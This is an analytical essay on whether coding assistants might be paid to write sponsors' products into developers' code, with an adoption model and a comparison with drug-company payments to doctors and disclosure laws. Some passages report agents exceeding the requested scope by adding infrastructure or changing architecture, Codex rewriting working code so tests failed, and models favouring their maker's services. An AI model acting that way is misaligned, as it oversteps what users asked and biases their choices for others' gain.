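The makers' promises cover different things. GitHub's statement rules out advertisements on GitHub, but the company did not regard its own product tips as advertisements, even when they named another company's software. OpenAI accepts advertisements but promises independent answers. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements and of product placements that users had not asked for, which is the closest of the three promises to a ban on paid defaults.

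Companies can also benefit from an assistant's choices without buying an advertisement. A high position in an assistant maker's plugin directory would be valuable to a vendor, although no maker seems to have announced that it sells them. Partnerships are more common. Raycast got thousands of mentions because its extension was useful to GitHub. OpenAI's hosting platform runs on Cloudflare, so every application that OpenAI's Dots publish there adds to Cloudflare's use. OpenAI bought Statsig and Anthropic bought Bun, so each company owns a developer tool that its own agent can recommend without payment from a third party.

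### No known case of a paid default in code

There seems to be no public case of a vendor paying an assistant's maker and the assistant then writing the vendor's product into developers' code. Copilot's tips and Notion's upgrade offer promoted those companies' own products. The affiliate links in the census did involve money from other companies, but the census covered only what each server returned, not what agents did with it.

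The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. Manson's team could spot the Raycast tip because it was a promotional sentence in the middle of a typo correction, and the Notion user could ask the agent where the link had come from. A line of code that imports a sponsor's library would stand out much less. In medicine, Practice Fusion's contract with Purdue became public only through a federal investigation.

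## Estimating how far a biased default would shift adoption

No paid default in code is known, so nobody has measured how one affects a market. A simple model can still estimate the size of the effect under stated assumptions and show which of those assumptions most need better evidence.

### A model of adoption

Take one kind of task, such as sending email, and one product that does it. The product's adoption share is the share of projects in the category that use it. Suppose that a commercial interest makes a coding assistant choose this product more often from some date onwards. The effect on adoption depends on four quantities:

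- d is the change in the assistant's pick rate, in percentage points.
- a is the share of new choices that the biased assistant makes and the developer keeps.
- r is the share of projects that choose afresh each year, either because they are new or because they are replacing the product they had.
- b is the strength with which present popularity raises later choices. If b is 0.5, ten extra points of adoption bring five extra points of later choices.

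Let x(t) be the product's extra adoption share t years after the bias begins, compared with the share it would otherwise have had. Each year, a share 1 − r of projects keep what they have, so the extra share among them stays at x(t). The other projects choose afresh. Among these, the bias adds a·d to the product's share, and its extra popularity adds b·x(t). Together the two groups give

x(t+1) = (1 − r)·x(t) + r·(a·d + b·x(t)).

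In the long run x stops changing, which means that x = a·d + b·x. Call the solution L:

L = a·d/(1 − b).

Adding up the rounds of feedback gives the same result. The direct gain of a·d brings a further gain of b·a·d, which brings b²·a·d, and so on. The sum is finite only if b is below 1. If b equals 1, the product gains r·a·d every year, and if b is above 1, the gains accelerate until few projects are left to win.

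Subtracting L from both sides of the yearly equation gives the path towards it:

x(t+1) − L = (1 − r(1 − b))·(x(t) − L).

The distance to L therefore shrinks by the same factor every year. It starts at L, because x(0) is zero, so after t years

x(t) = L·(1 − (1 − r(1 − b))^t).

Suppose a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and r = 0.2. Suppose also that the assistant picks the product 30 percent of the time, and the bias raises this by 4.8 percent, the estimated effect of the average payment on a doctor's brand-name prescriptions. Then d is 1.44 percentage points, and the long-run gain is 0.5 × 1.44/0.5 = 1.44 points. The yearly factor is 0.9, so the product achieves 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, of that gain in five years. This is 0.59 points, which most vendors would struggle to notice in their sales.

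If the bias instead raises the pick rate from 30 to 60 percent, the product gains about 12 points in five years and 30 in the long run. A 30-point jump in the pick rate is far larger than the effects in the medical evidence, but it is within the range of differences between models. Catal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, working as an agent, used Google's services 39 points more often than the controls did.

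### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows the gain from a 30-point rise in pick rate, with r still at 0.2. Each cell gives the gain after five years, then the long-run gain, in percentage points.

| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.25 | 5.0 / 7.5 | 6.1 / 15 | 6.9 / 37.5 |
| a = 0.5 | 10.1 / 15 | 12.3 / 30 | 13.8 / 75 |
| a = 0.75 | 15.1 / 22.5 | 18.4 / 45 | 20.8 / 112.5 |

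Over five years, *a* matters much more than *b*. Tripling *a* triples the gain, while raising *b* from 0 to 0.8 increases it by less than 40 percent, because feedback has had little time to build up. In the long run, *b* matters most. The model is linear and has no ceiling, so its two largest long-run figures exceed the 70 points that a product starting with 30 percent of projects could gain. Its long-run forecasts are therefore unreliable when *b* is high.

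The renewal rate, r, does not affect the long-run gain, but it determines how soon the gain arrives. With a and b both at 0.5, the five-year gain is 6.8 points if r is 0.1 and 20.2 points if r is 0.4.

The largest uncertainty is d. Its values in the two examples differ by a factor of about 20, so the results differ by the same factor. One good experiment that gave a coding agent a sponsor would help more than better estimates of the other three quantities.

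When a sponsor leaves, d returns to zero in the model. In the worked example, the extra share then shrinks by a tenth each year, so a product that had gained 12.3 points in five years would still have 7.3 of them five years later.

### How often assistants choose and developers agree

The quantity a combines how many choices the assistant makes and how many of those the developer keeps. Agents write a lot of code. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub figures showing that the share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17 percent in March 2026 to over 40 percent in September. But GitHub sells a coding agent, and the figure gives more weight to an agent that opens many small pull requests than to one that plans a whole application.

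Most pull requests also don't involve choosing a product. In the study by Twist and Zhang, 1.3 percent of agents' pull requests added a dependency. Maintainers merged 57.4 percent of those, compared with 72.5 percent of all the agents' pull requests. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counts far more dependency changes, with 53,277 in 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the same collection. That count includes removals and version updates, which don't introduce a new product, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two methods also detect different things.

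The figure is higher for databases. The software company Databricks says agents create 80 percent of new databases on Neon, which it owns (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But developers may have told the agents to use Neon, so this doesn't measure how often agents chose it. Many of these databases are also temporary copies for testing, so counting them overstates the number of new projects.

The best evidence on what developers keep comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-chat* collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their exchanges with coding agents, and traced each committed line to the agent or the human. Agents wrote 55.3 percent of the committed lines on average. In 41.1 percent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed lines. The share of such sessions rose from under a fifth in February to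 over half in recent months.

Developers also committed only 59.4 percent of the code that agents produced. The share was 65 percent in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, which Baumann and colleagues point out could mean that the agent did better work or that the developer checked less. Users objected to what the agent had done, or interrupted it, in about half of all turns.

These figures make a = 0.5 look reasonable, but they count lines of code rather than products. A developer might discard half the code that connects an application to Resend and still use Resend, or keep nearly all of it and replace the one line that imports Resend. The developers were also early adopters who had opted in to public logging, and about 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code. No study seems to have measured how often developers keep the product an agent chose.

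Acceptance was even lower in an older controlled trial of the coding tool Cursor, where developers accepted less than 44 percent of what it generated. The trial is described in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). That agent had limited abilities and worked interactively, so today's figure is probably higher.

There is little sign that developers hurry to replace an agent's code once a project accepts it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from merged pull requests in 215 projects. Code from agents that a person supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally stayed unmodified for longer than human code. For Devin, which works autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15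 of 22 cross-project analyses showed that developers modified its code sooner. Only 3 did after Rahman and colleagues accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Code can also survive because nobody looks at it, so survival doesn't prove that developers were satisfied.

### What makes a developer step in

The estimate depends on the override rate for the choices that the bias changes, which may differ from the average override rate. In Inderst and Ottaviani's commission model, a payment changes the advice only when two products suit the customer about equally well. If the same is true of code, developers will have little reason to object to the choices that the bias changes, so *a* will be higher for those choices than for agents' choices in general.

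The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Developers mainly intervened when an agent departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. About 65 percent wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to check when the instructions were ambiguous. An agent that chose a sponsor's email service and sent the invitations correctly would have done what the developer asked.

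Developers often don't remove even unrequested additions when they first see them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions and describes agents that treated a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or change a project's architecture. Developers took over the work in 13.33 percent of the episodes in which an agent exceeded the request. That figure is a lower bound on how often they resisted, because they could also have corrected the agent with another message. Lulla and Zhang warn that a developer who doesn't review changes systematically may learn of an added dependency only from a security audit or a licence scan.

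A developer who thinks to override an agent can do so with little effort. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on projects in which an instruction file contradicted the existing code. Adding one sentence that resolved the conflict in favour of the code raised the share of the agents' choices that matched the code by 87.2 percentage points, to 91.4 percent. A team could use a similar sentence to keep its current email service.

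In the same experiment, when the sentence was absent, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. A starter template that names a sponsor's product could similarly influence an agent long after the developer has forgotten the file. Instructions therefore lower *a* when the developer writes them but may raise it when a vendor does.

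Another reason for caution about a = 0.5 is that a covers only the choices made through the biased assistant. If all assistants together make half of the lasting choices, and one company's assistant accounts for half of those, a sponsor that pays only this company faces a = 0.25. Its five-year gain in the large example falls from 12.3 to 6.1 points. Choices may become harder to assign to a single company. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GitHub's new Copilot Fusion decides which model or mix of models handles each step of a task. A vendor that paid the maker of one model would influence only some of those steps, whereas GitHub could influence all of them through Copilot's own instructions.

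### How often projects choose again

It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* gives GitHub's count of 630 million repositories, over 121 million of them new that year. New repositories were therefore about 19 percent of the total, close to the assumed r of 0.2. The agreement is partly coincidence, because many repositories are abandoned exercises or copies, and removing them would change both numbers. The count of new repositories also leaves out established projects that switch products, and including them would raise r.

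A biased default may shift a vendor's revenue more slowly than its share of projects. Customers with large applications tend to pay the most for a database or login service and also have the most code to rewrite before they can leave it, so r is probably lower when weighted by spending than when weighted by projects. If so, a biased default would win many small customers years before it changed vendors' shares of revenue. Agents may also make switching easier by doing the rewriting themselves, which would raise r. A higher r would help a sponsor win projects sooner, but it would also help rivals win them back after the bias ended.

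None of the studies discussed here measures how often projects replace an email service or a database. Catal and colleagues come closest. They found that a provider chosen in a project's first file tends to reappear in later files, which suggests that r is low for products that many files share. But their agents built each project in one go, and nobody tried to migrate it afterwards.

### Whether popularity feeds on itself

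A product's popularity could lead more developers to choose it later, because future models learn from code that uses it, developers take familiar tools to their next job, and other companies write software that works with it. Popularity mattered before coding assistants existed. Gu and colleagues cite research by Meyerovich and Rabkin which found that a language's libraries, existing code and community influenced its adoption more than its technical merits did. In Gu and colleagues' own tests, models worked better in popular languages and frameworks, so assistants may strengthen this pattern. They leave open how much of the advantage is due to AI and how much existed before.

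Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tracked the spread of an actual default in finished work by examining 61,565 public programs for contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to analyse data. Such programs often set a random seed, a number that makes their random steps repeatable. Almost any number will do, but many programmers choose 42 as a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 as the seed rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to 91.9 percent by May 2026.

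Before ChatGPT, the share had been rising by 0.3 points a month. Burtch writes that the monthly rise then tripled to 0.92 points, but in the regression 0.92 is added to the old trend, so the new rate is about 1.2 points a month. The higher rate also fits the total rise better.

This might be what strong feedback looks like, with a model that always writes the most common number making a popular choice nearly universal, at least until developers object. Developers have no reason to object to 42, but they might object to a default database because they have to pay for it. The evidence linking the rise to AI is also incomplete. Burtch compared programs by the same contestant and within the same contest, and found that programs whose comments looked entirely AI-written were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those whose comments looked entirely human. That is much less than the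 total rise of about 50 points. The test may have missed a lot of AI use, or people may have copied the number from each other's programs, which would itself be a form of feedback.

Burtch also found that variable names and routine steps such as loading data became more alike, but the choice of machine-learning algorithms did not. This is probably because contestants told the assistant which algorithm to use and left the rest to it. If so, feedback in product choices would be strongest among developers who don't care which product they get.

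Some evidence also points against a high b. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) examined the Python libraries that models recommended in answer to programmers' questions, and concluded that some models, including GPT-4 Turbo, did not lean towards either very popular or niche libraries. But it seems to compare each model with the typical recommendation across all the models, which would hide a preference for popular libraries that they all shared. Claude Code's avoidance of Redux and its switch from Prisma to the younger Drizzle are more convincing evidence that popularity doesn't secure a product's position.

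The value 0.5 for b is therefore a guess. Asking each new generation of models the same questions, and comparing the answers with how common each product was in the public code that generation was trained on, would improve the estimate. Even then, a product's quality could increase both its use and its recommendations, which would make the estimate of b too high.

### What changes between doctors and coding assistants

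The 4.8 percent effect in the first example was measured for payments to doctors. A coding assistant's sponsor might get a larger or smaller effect for several reasons.

A default's wider reach raises the estimate. The 4.8 percent effect applies only to doctors who received payments. In the sample for *The Cost of Influence*, only about 16 percent of the physicians in Maine and New Hampshire had received one for a diabetes drug, so the average effect across all of those physicians is below 1 percent. A change to a coding model or its system prompt reaches every user of the product at once, so its effect would not be diluted in this way. The wide reach also makes the change easier to discover, because a rival may see its sign-ups fall suddenly in many places. The risk of discovery should make a maker more reluctant to accept a sponsor's deal, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a deal that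 goes ahead.

A model feels no gratitude, so a payment has no effect until the assistant's maker acts on it, which lowers the estimate. But the maker can then choose how strongly to bias the model, whereas a drug company can't set how strongly a payment influences a doctor. In the flight-booking experiment, a mild suggestion was enough to sway most models. If a maker cooperates, d could be many times larger than in medicine.

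The Practice Fusion alert also reached all of its users at once, but its effect was only 5.9 percent while it ran. An effect of that size would mean a five-year gain of 0.7 points in the worked example. But doctors could ignore the alert, and Li and Zhou cite research in which radiologists gave an AI's reading too little weight compared with their own. A coding agent carries out its own choice, so the estimate should be higher for coding agents than for medicine, especially for developers who let agents work unsupervised.

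Developers can test a product and replace it, which should lower a and raise r. A developer can send a thousand emails through two services and compare the results in an afternoon, whereas a doctor can't try two statins on the same patient at once. Testing offers less protection against problems that take months to appear, such as price increases and outages. It also helps only if the developer knows there was a choice, and most participants in the test by Zhang and colleagues didn't notice that a service had been replaced. Some developers might also lose the ability to judge services. Li and Zhou cite a study of 19 endoscopists who became worse at detecting cancer once they no longer had AI assistance. If delegating choices has a similar effect on developers, a would rise over time, but that study is small and concerns a visual skill.

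The medical figure already reflects some refusals, because researchers count filled prescriptions rather than recommendations. Using it as d and then multiplying by a discounts for refusals twice, so the small example is somewhat too low even if developers respond exactly as patients do.

A free library usually has no seller who would profit from paying to have it recommended, so sponsorship should have almost no effect in many categories. The effect should be larger for commercial services with a free plan. Doctors responded most strongly to payments when subsidies left their patients paying little, and a developer may likewise accept a service without much thought if the first month costs nothing. Regulation limits the effect in medicine, since a drug has to pass clinical trials and suit the diagnosis before a payment can matter. An email service needs no such approval, and many tasks can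 be done by several similar services, so a sponsor could change more choices than in medicine.

For a commercial service with close substitutes and a maker willing to cooperate, most of these differences raise the estimate above the medical figure, so the gain of 0.59 points is better treated as a low case than as a forecast. The 12-point gain is a high case, in which a strong bias reaches half of all lasting choices. Without a measured sponsor effect in code, there is no good basis for choosing a single figure between them.

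### Who would bear the cost

Users lose if the sponsor's product costs more or suits them less than the one they would otherwise have used. Suppose, for illustration, that a category has a million projects and the sponsor charges $10 a month more than its rival. After five years, the 12-point gain would cost users about $15 million a year, and the 0.59-point gain about $700,000. Each affected project would cost only $120 more a year, which few users would bother to investigate. Users on a free plan might lose nothing until they outgrow it.

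Rival vendors lose as many points of adoption as the sponsor gains, unless the projects would otherwise have used code of their own instead of a vendor's. Supabase, a database service, shows how much a vendor can depend on agents. *Supabase at $170M/year growing 221% YoY* (Asplund, 2026) reports that agents create more than 60 percent of its new databases. The research firm Sacra estimated that Supabase's annual revenue had reached $170 million in May 2026, more than three times what it was a year earlier. Agents' choices probably contributed to this growth, though the estimate doesn't show how much. Supabase's position also looks insecure, because a company that controls an assistant can replace a vendor without paying or persuading anyone else, and Lovable and Bolt.new, two services that build applications from a description, have already launched their own databases.

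Unpaid maintainers could lose whether a coding agent passes over their library or favors it. If an agent installs a sponsor's service where it would have used a free library, the library loses users who might have reported bugs or contributed code. If the agent makes the library its default, the maintainer may get many more requests for help from people who never chose the library and don't think of paying for it. A popular default could also attract donations or a job offer. Working out how these effects balance would take evidence that the adoption model doesn't provide.

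Some security risks aren't visible to users who look only at their own projects. Burtch distinguishes between two dangers. One is that many systems may depend on the same component, so that its failure affects them all, as happened with outages at Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike. The other is that many people may follow the same adviser and so make the same mistake. A dominant coding assistant could combine the two by mistakenly choosing the same component for many projects.

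*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications built almost entirely by agents and found that 96 percent were web applications and that React, Vite, Tailwind CSS and shadcn/ui were the predominant technologies. All four are free, so this concentration can arise without a sponsor, but it shows that a flaw in one default could affect many projects.

Agents may also make such flaws slower to fix. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, 2.46 percent of agents' dependency decisions introduced a version with a known vulnerability, a higher rate than for humans. Moving to a safe version required a major upgrade, which can break existing code, in 36.8 percent of the agents' cases and 12.9 percent of the humans'. Agents and humans may have worked on different kinds of project, so the comparison doesn't prove that agents choose worse. But if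 one assistant gave thousands of projects the same outdated version, they would all need the same disruptive upgrade.

### When concentration helps

A common default also has benefits. A widely used library gets more testing, more people look for its flaws, and one fix can protect everyone who installs the update. New colleagues are more likely to know it. Agents make fewer mistakes with well-documented tools, so projects that use those tools should be easier to change later. For a choice like the random seed, everyone can pick the same number without harm.

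A sponsor could even improve the outcome. When asked for a login system, Claude Code most often wrote its own, and logins are easy to get wrong. If a payment moved inexperienced developers to a well-maintained login service, they might pay more but have safer applications. However, a careless vendor could buy the same position, so the payment does not ensure this benefit.

The effect on competition depends on which vendor pays. Suppose three products have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the projects in a category. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If the second product's vendor pays and takes 12 points from the leader, the index falls to 0.42. If the leader's vendor pays and takes 12 points from the second product, it rises to 0.56. A challenger's payment could therefore make a market less concentrated, and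 the resulting competition might lower prices. However, the leading vendor has more revenue to outbid the challenger, and with strong popularity feedback it would also have more to lose.

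## What disclosure and gift bans achieved in medicine

Governments and hospitals have tried two main remedies for drug companies' influence on doctors. Disclosure laws make companies publish what they give doctors, while restrictions ban some gifts or keep sales representatives away. The United States has relied mostly on disclosure, through Open Payments.

### How Open Payments works

Congress created the database through the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, and the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it. It covers physicians, teaching hospitals and, since 2021, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and members of some similar professions. Companies report research payments, doctors' ownership stakes in the company, and "general" payments, which include meals, gifts, travel and speaking fees.

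For 2026, CMS's *Data Collection* exempts gifts under $13.82 from reporting unless the recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13, in which case the company must report everything. A representative could therefore bring a doctor eleven $12 lunches in 2026 without any of them appearing in the database.

According to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026), companies submit the previous year's records in February and March. Recipients can then check their entries until May 15, though they don't have to. A doctor who thinks an entry is wrong disputes it with the company, which has until May 30 to make corrections before CMS publishes the data by June 30. A lunch bought for a doctor in January 2025 thus became public about seventeen months later. CMS's *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026) adds that companies can ask to delay publication of payments for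 research on new products.

Enforcement is mild. In fiscal year 2025, CMS contacted 1,211 companies about their reporting, sent nine warning letters, completed four audits and imposed no fines. As a result, companies corrected or updated 2,170 of the year's more than 16 million records. The small number of changes could mean that the data are accurate or that few people check them.

PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* gives the latest figures, which are for 2025. Companies reported 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion, including $9.50 billion for research, $3.92 billion in general payments and $1.25 billion in ownership stakes. The recipients included 667,898 physicians and 362,261 other clinicians.

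General payments have grown by 26 percent since 2018, when they totaled $3.12 billion. CMS's reporting threshold, which follows consumer prices, rose by 28 percent over the same years, so general payments have roughly kept pace with inflation, although the database now covers more professions. Publication hasn't ended the payments, but we can't tell from these totals how large they would have been without it.

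### What patients learned

Congress hoped that patients would use the data to judge their doctors' advice. *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested this by surveying the same 2,180 adults in September 2014, just before CMS released the first data, and again two years later. Residents of Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont served as the comparison group because those states had already published similar data under their own laws.

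Before the release, about 4 percent of respondents said they knew whether their own doctor had accepted payments. Two years later the figure was 3 percent, and the difference-in-differences was close to zero. Awareness of industry payments as an issue rose by 8.7 percentage points in the newly covered states and by 5.6 points in the comparison states, but the difference was not significant.

The only significant effect was a 9.6-point increase, relative to the comparison states, in the share of people who knew that the data were public. In the newly covered states, the share rose by only 3.2 points. Most of the effect came from a 6.7-point fall in the comparison states, which had just 208 respondents. Kanter and colleagues think that news coverage around the first release had briefly raised awareness there. Subtracting that fall is reasonable if awareness would otherwise have faded in the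 newly covered states too, but even after the rise, only 13 percent of people in those states knew the data existed.

Publishing the payments may also have made patients slightly less trusting. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) analysed the 1,388 respondents who had kept the same doctor. Trust in that doctor, on a scale from 5 to 25, started at 20.5 and fell by 0.56 points relative to the comparison states. It fell whether or not the respondent knew of any payment, so doctors who had accepted nothing may have lost some trust too. Critical news reports about large payments are a plausible cause. The change is small, though, and the comparison group had only 144 people.

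### How doctors and companies responded

Disclosure might change how doctors behave even if patients never check the database, because doctors don't want to appear in it. Much of the evidence comes from a 2009 Massachusetts law. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, compared doctors in Massachusetts border counties with doctors just across the state line. After the law, the Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics.

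The size of the effect is hard to believe. *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (Guest, 2017) reports decreases of 40 to 59 percent for brand-name drugs and 32 to 46 percent for generics, based on an earlier version of the study. Makers of generics rarely pay doctors, so a law about payments should hardly affect generics. Manchanda suggested that doctors who were monitoring themselves had begun to prescribe too little. A change unrelated to the law, such as in who belonged to the insurance plans that supplied the data, could also have reduced both kinds of prescription.

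In *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, Chao and Larkin (2022) studied the same law using data on 5,730 doctors in five states and also found that brand-name prescribing fell. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports a fall of about 4 percent among doctors at hospitals attached to medical schools. The fall began before Massachusetts had released any data, so patients' reactions to the data can't explain it. Chao and Larkin think some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid appearing biased.

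It is less clear which doctors responded. In their published abstract, Chao and Larkin attribute the effect to doctors who had prescribed the most brand-name drugs. But UCLA Anderson Review, describing a smaller sample, reports that high prescribers and the doctors with the largest payments did not change.

A more serious problem with treating Massachusetts as a test of disclosure is that the state's law also banned gifts and restricted meals, according to *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025). Doctors there may have prescribed less because they received fewer meals, not because the meals were disclosed.

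The national law is a better test of disclosure because it banned nothing. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont, where disclosure was already in force, as a control group with doctors in neighbouring states. Among 1,249 doctors near the borders, new prescriptions for brand-name statins fell by 7 percent relative to the control group, and by 15 percent among the third of doctors with the highest drug spending. Generic prescribing hardly changed, which makes this result more credible than the one from Massachusetts.

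The effect was also small in absolute terms. Doctors in the newly covered states each wrote about 0.4 new brand-name statin prescriptions a month for patients of the three insurers in the data. A 7 percent fall from that level is about one fewer prescription per doctor every three years.

The law's expansion in 2021 had an even smaller effect. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the newly covered nurse practitioners and physician assistants with physicians, whose reporting rules had not changed. The generic share of the newly covered group's prescriptions started at 85 percent and rose by 0.23 percentage points more than the physicians' share. Nadeem and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter clinically.

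The evidence on payments themselves is mixed. In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) tracked meals and travel paid for by four large drug companies. After the national law, the companies bought meals for nearly 900 fewer doctors a year in the average state bordering Massachusetts or Minnesota, relative to those two states. Travel payments did not change significantly.

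Strict enforcement may well matter, but the 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues doesn't establish that it does. They credit the strict Massachusetts law with cutting travel payments by 44 percent and conclude that weaker laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia achieved little. However, they compared Massachusetts with one other state, Maryland, over four years. Their corresponding estimate for Minnesota was larger, at about 51 percent, but narrowly missed statistical significance.

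Publishing payments can help companies choose whom to pay. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) tracked payments from 16 diabetes brands to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Average payments did not change significantly after the data went online, but payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. Manchanda told Medical Xpress (2019) that companies could now see which doctors their rivals paid, and seemed to move money towards their own most loyal doctors.

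Companies may also have switched to smaller gifts. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* links the national law to a higher number of general payments, mostly for food and drink, and a lower median value. The paper suggests that this may have reduced undue influence, which is doubtful because even very small payments affected prescribing in Carey, Lieber and Miller's study.

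In both Massachusetts and the national study, prescribing fell before anyone could look up a payment. Some doctors seem to have responded more to the prospect of their payments being made public than to the publication itself.

### What researchers and prosecutors gained

Disclosure has most clearly benefited researchers. Nearly all the recent US studies of lunches and prescribing depend on Open Payments. Voluntary schemes are much less useful for research. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that only 55 percent of payments in the United Kingdom appear under an individual's name, because doctors there can opt out of being named. If the doctors with the most to hide opt out most often, a study of the rest will be misleading.

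The benefit to prosecutors is harder to establish. *Physicians payment in the United States between 2014 and 2018* mentions prosecutions under the Anti-Kickback Statute and the False Claims Act among the responses to such payments, but it is unclear how often the database started or strengthened a case. An entry can show that a company paid a doctor, but to prove a kickback, prosecutors must also show that someone knowingly paid to generate business, and for that they need emails, contracts or witnesses.

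### When disclosure makes advice worse

A law could require advisers to tell their clients directly about a conflict of interest, instead of leaving them to search a database. Laboratory experiments suggest that direct disclosure can backfire.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had participants estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Participants earned more for accurate estimates, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the participant's estimate was high. Disclosing the conflict made the advice more biased, and participants did not discount it enough.

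Suppose the jar holds $15. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $19, and the client takes off $1 and guesses $18. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $24, and the client, now suspicious, takes off $4 and guesses $20. The client's error has grown from $3 to $5. Disclosure helps only if the client's extra discount is larger than the adviser's extra exaggeration.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested two possible reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The first is strategic: advisers who expect clients to discount their advice can inflate it to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to serve themselves once they have warned the client.

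Clients have trouble discounting because a number affects their judgement even when they know it is unreliable. In his dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain describes a test in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat. The meaningless number strongly influenced their guesses.

Disclosure can also pressure a client who isn't fooled. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a client, a stranger who had to choose between two lotteries. Both people could see the prizes, and in an earlier test 98 percent of participants had preferred the first lottery. In two of the three conditions, the adviser could enter a lottery only if the client chose the second, worse one. In one of those two, the adviser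 had to disclose this in writing.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who recommended the worse lottery (%) | 7 | 77 | 88 |
| Clients who chose the worse lottery (%) | 7 | 42 | 76 |

Advisers gave slightly worse advice after disclosure, but the difference was not significant. Disclosure mainly changed how clients responded. When the adviser recommended the worse lottery, 81 percent of clients followed the advice with disclosure, compared with 53 percent without it. Clients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare this to giving money to a beggar one would have preferred to avoid.

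Some of these clients may have been generous, since they gave up only a chance at better gift cards and their choice won a stranger a prize. Patients would presumably be less willing to take a worse drug as a favour. But they also have to see their doctor again, which makes refusing harder. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018) reports four experiments, three of them about medical situations, in which clients also feared that rejecting the advice would show that they distrusted the adviser.

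### When disclosure helps

In the lottery experiments, clients felt less pressure if they learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser, or if either the adviser or the client was unaware that the other knew about it. Being able to decide in private or change their minds later also helped. A patient could get similar protection from a notice sent before the appointment and time to think before filling the prescription.

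Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that disclosure could make a blogger more persuasive because readers took it as a sign of expertise. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure, which is another reason time to think may help.

Some experiments have found that disclosure works well. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who has had lunch with a sales representative usually believes their own advice, so the patient can't easily tell how much to discount it. The coin jar and lottery experiments are also unrealistic, but they still show that disclosure can do harm.

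Open Payments avoids the social pressure of disclosure in person because patients can look up a doctor in private, but hardly any do. A doctor who discloses a payment face to face reaches every patient, but patients find it hardest to refuse the doctor's advice in that setting.

### Restrictions on visits and gifts

Restrictions don't depend on patients noticing or correctly interpreting disclosures. The consumer group Public Citizen cites Stanford's medical centre, which barred its doctors from accepting industry meals or gifts, even pens and mugs, and kept sales representatives out of areas where doctors treat patients or teach. The University of Michigan banned free drug samples from its hospitals and clinics, along with industry funding for continuing medical education.

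In the main study of such rules, published in 2017, Larkin and colleagues looked at academic medical centres that had restricted visits from sales representatives. Doctors at these centres prescribed significantly fewer of the promoted drugs and more generics, according to UCLA Anderson Review's summary. This is what one would expect if the visits had been drawing doctors away from cheaper alternatives. In Chao and Larkin's study of the Massachusetts law, by contrast, generic prescribing did not rise to replace the lost brand-name prescriptions.

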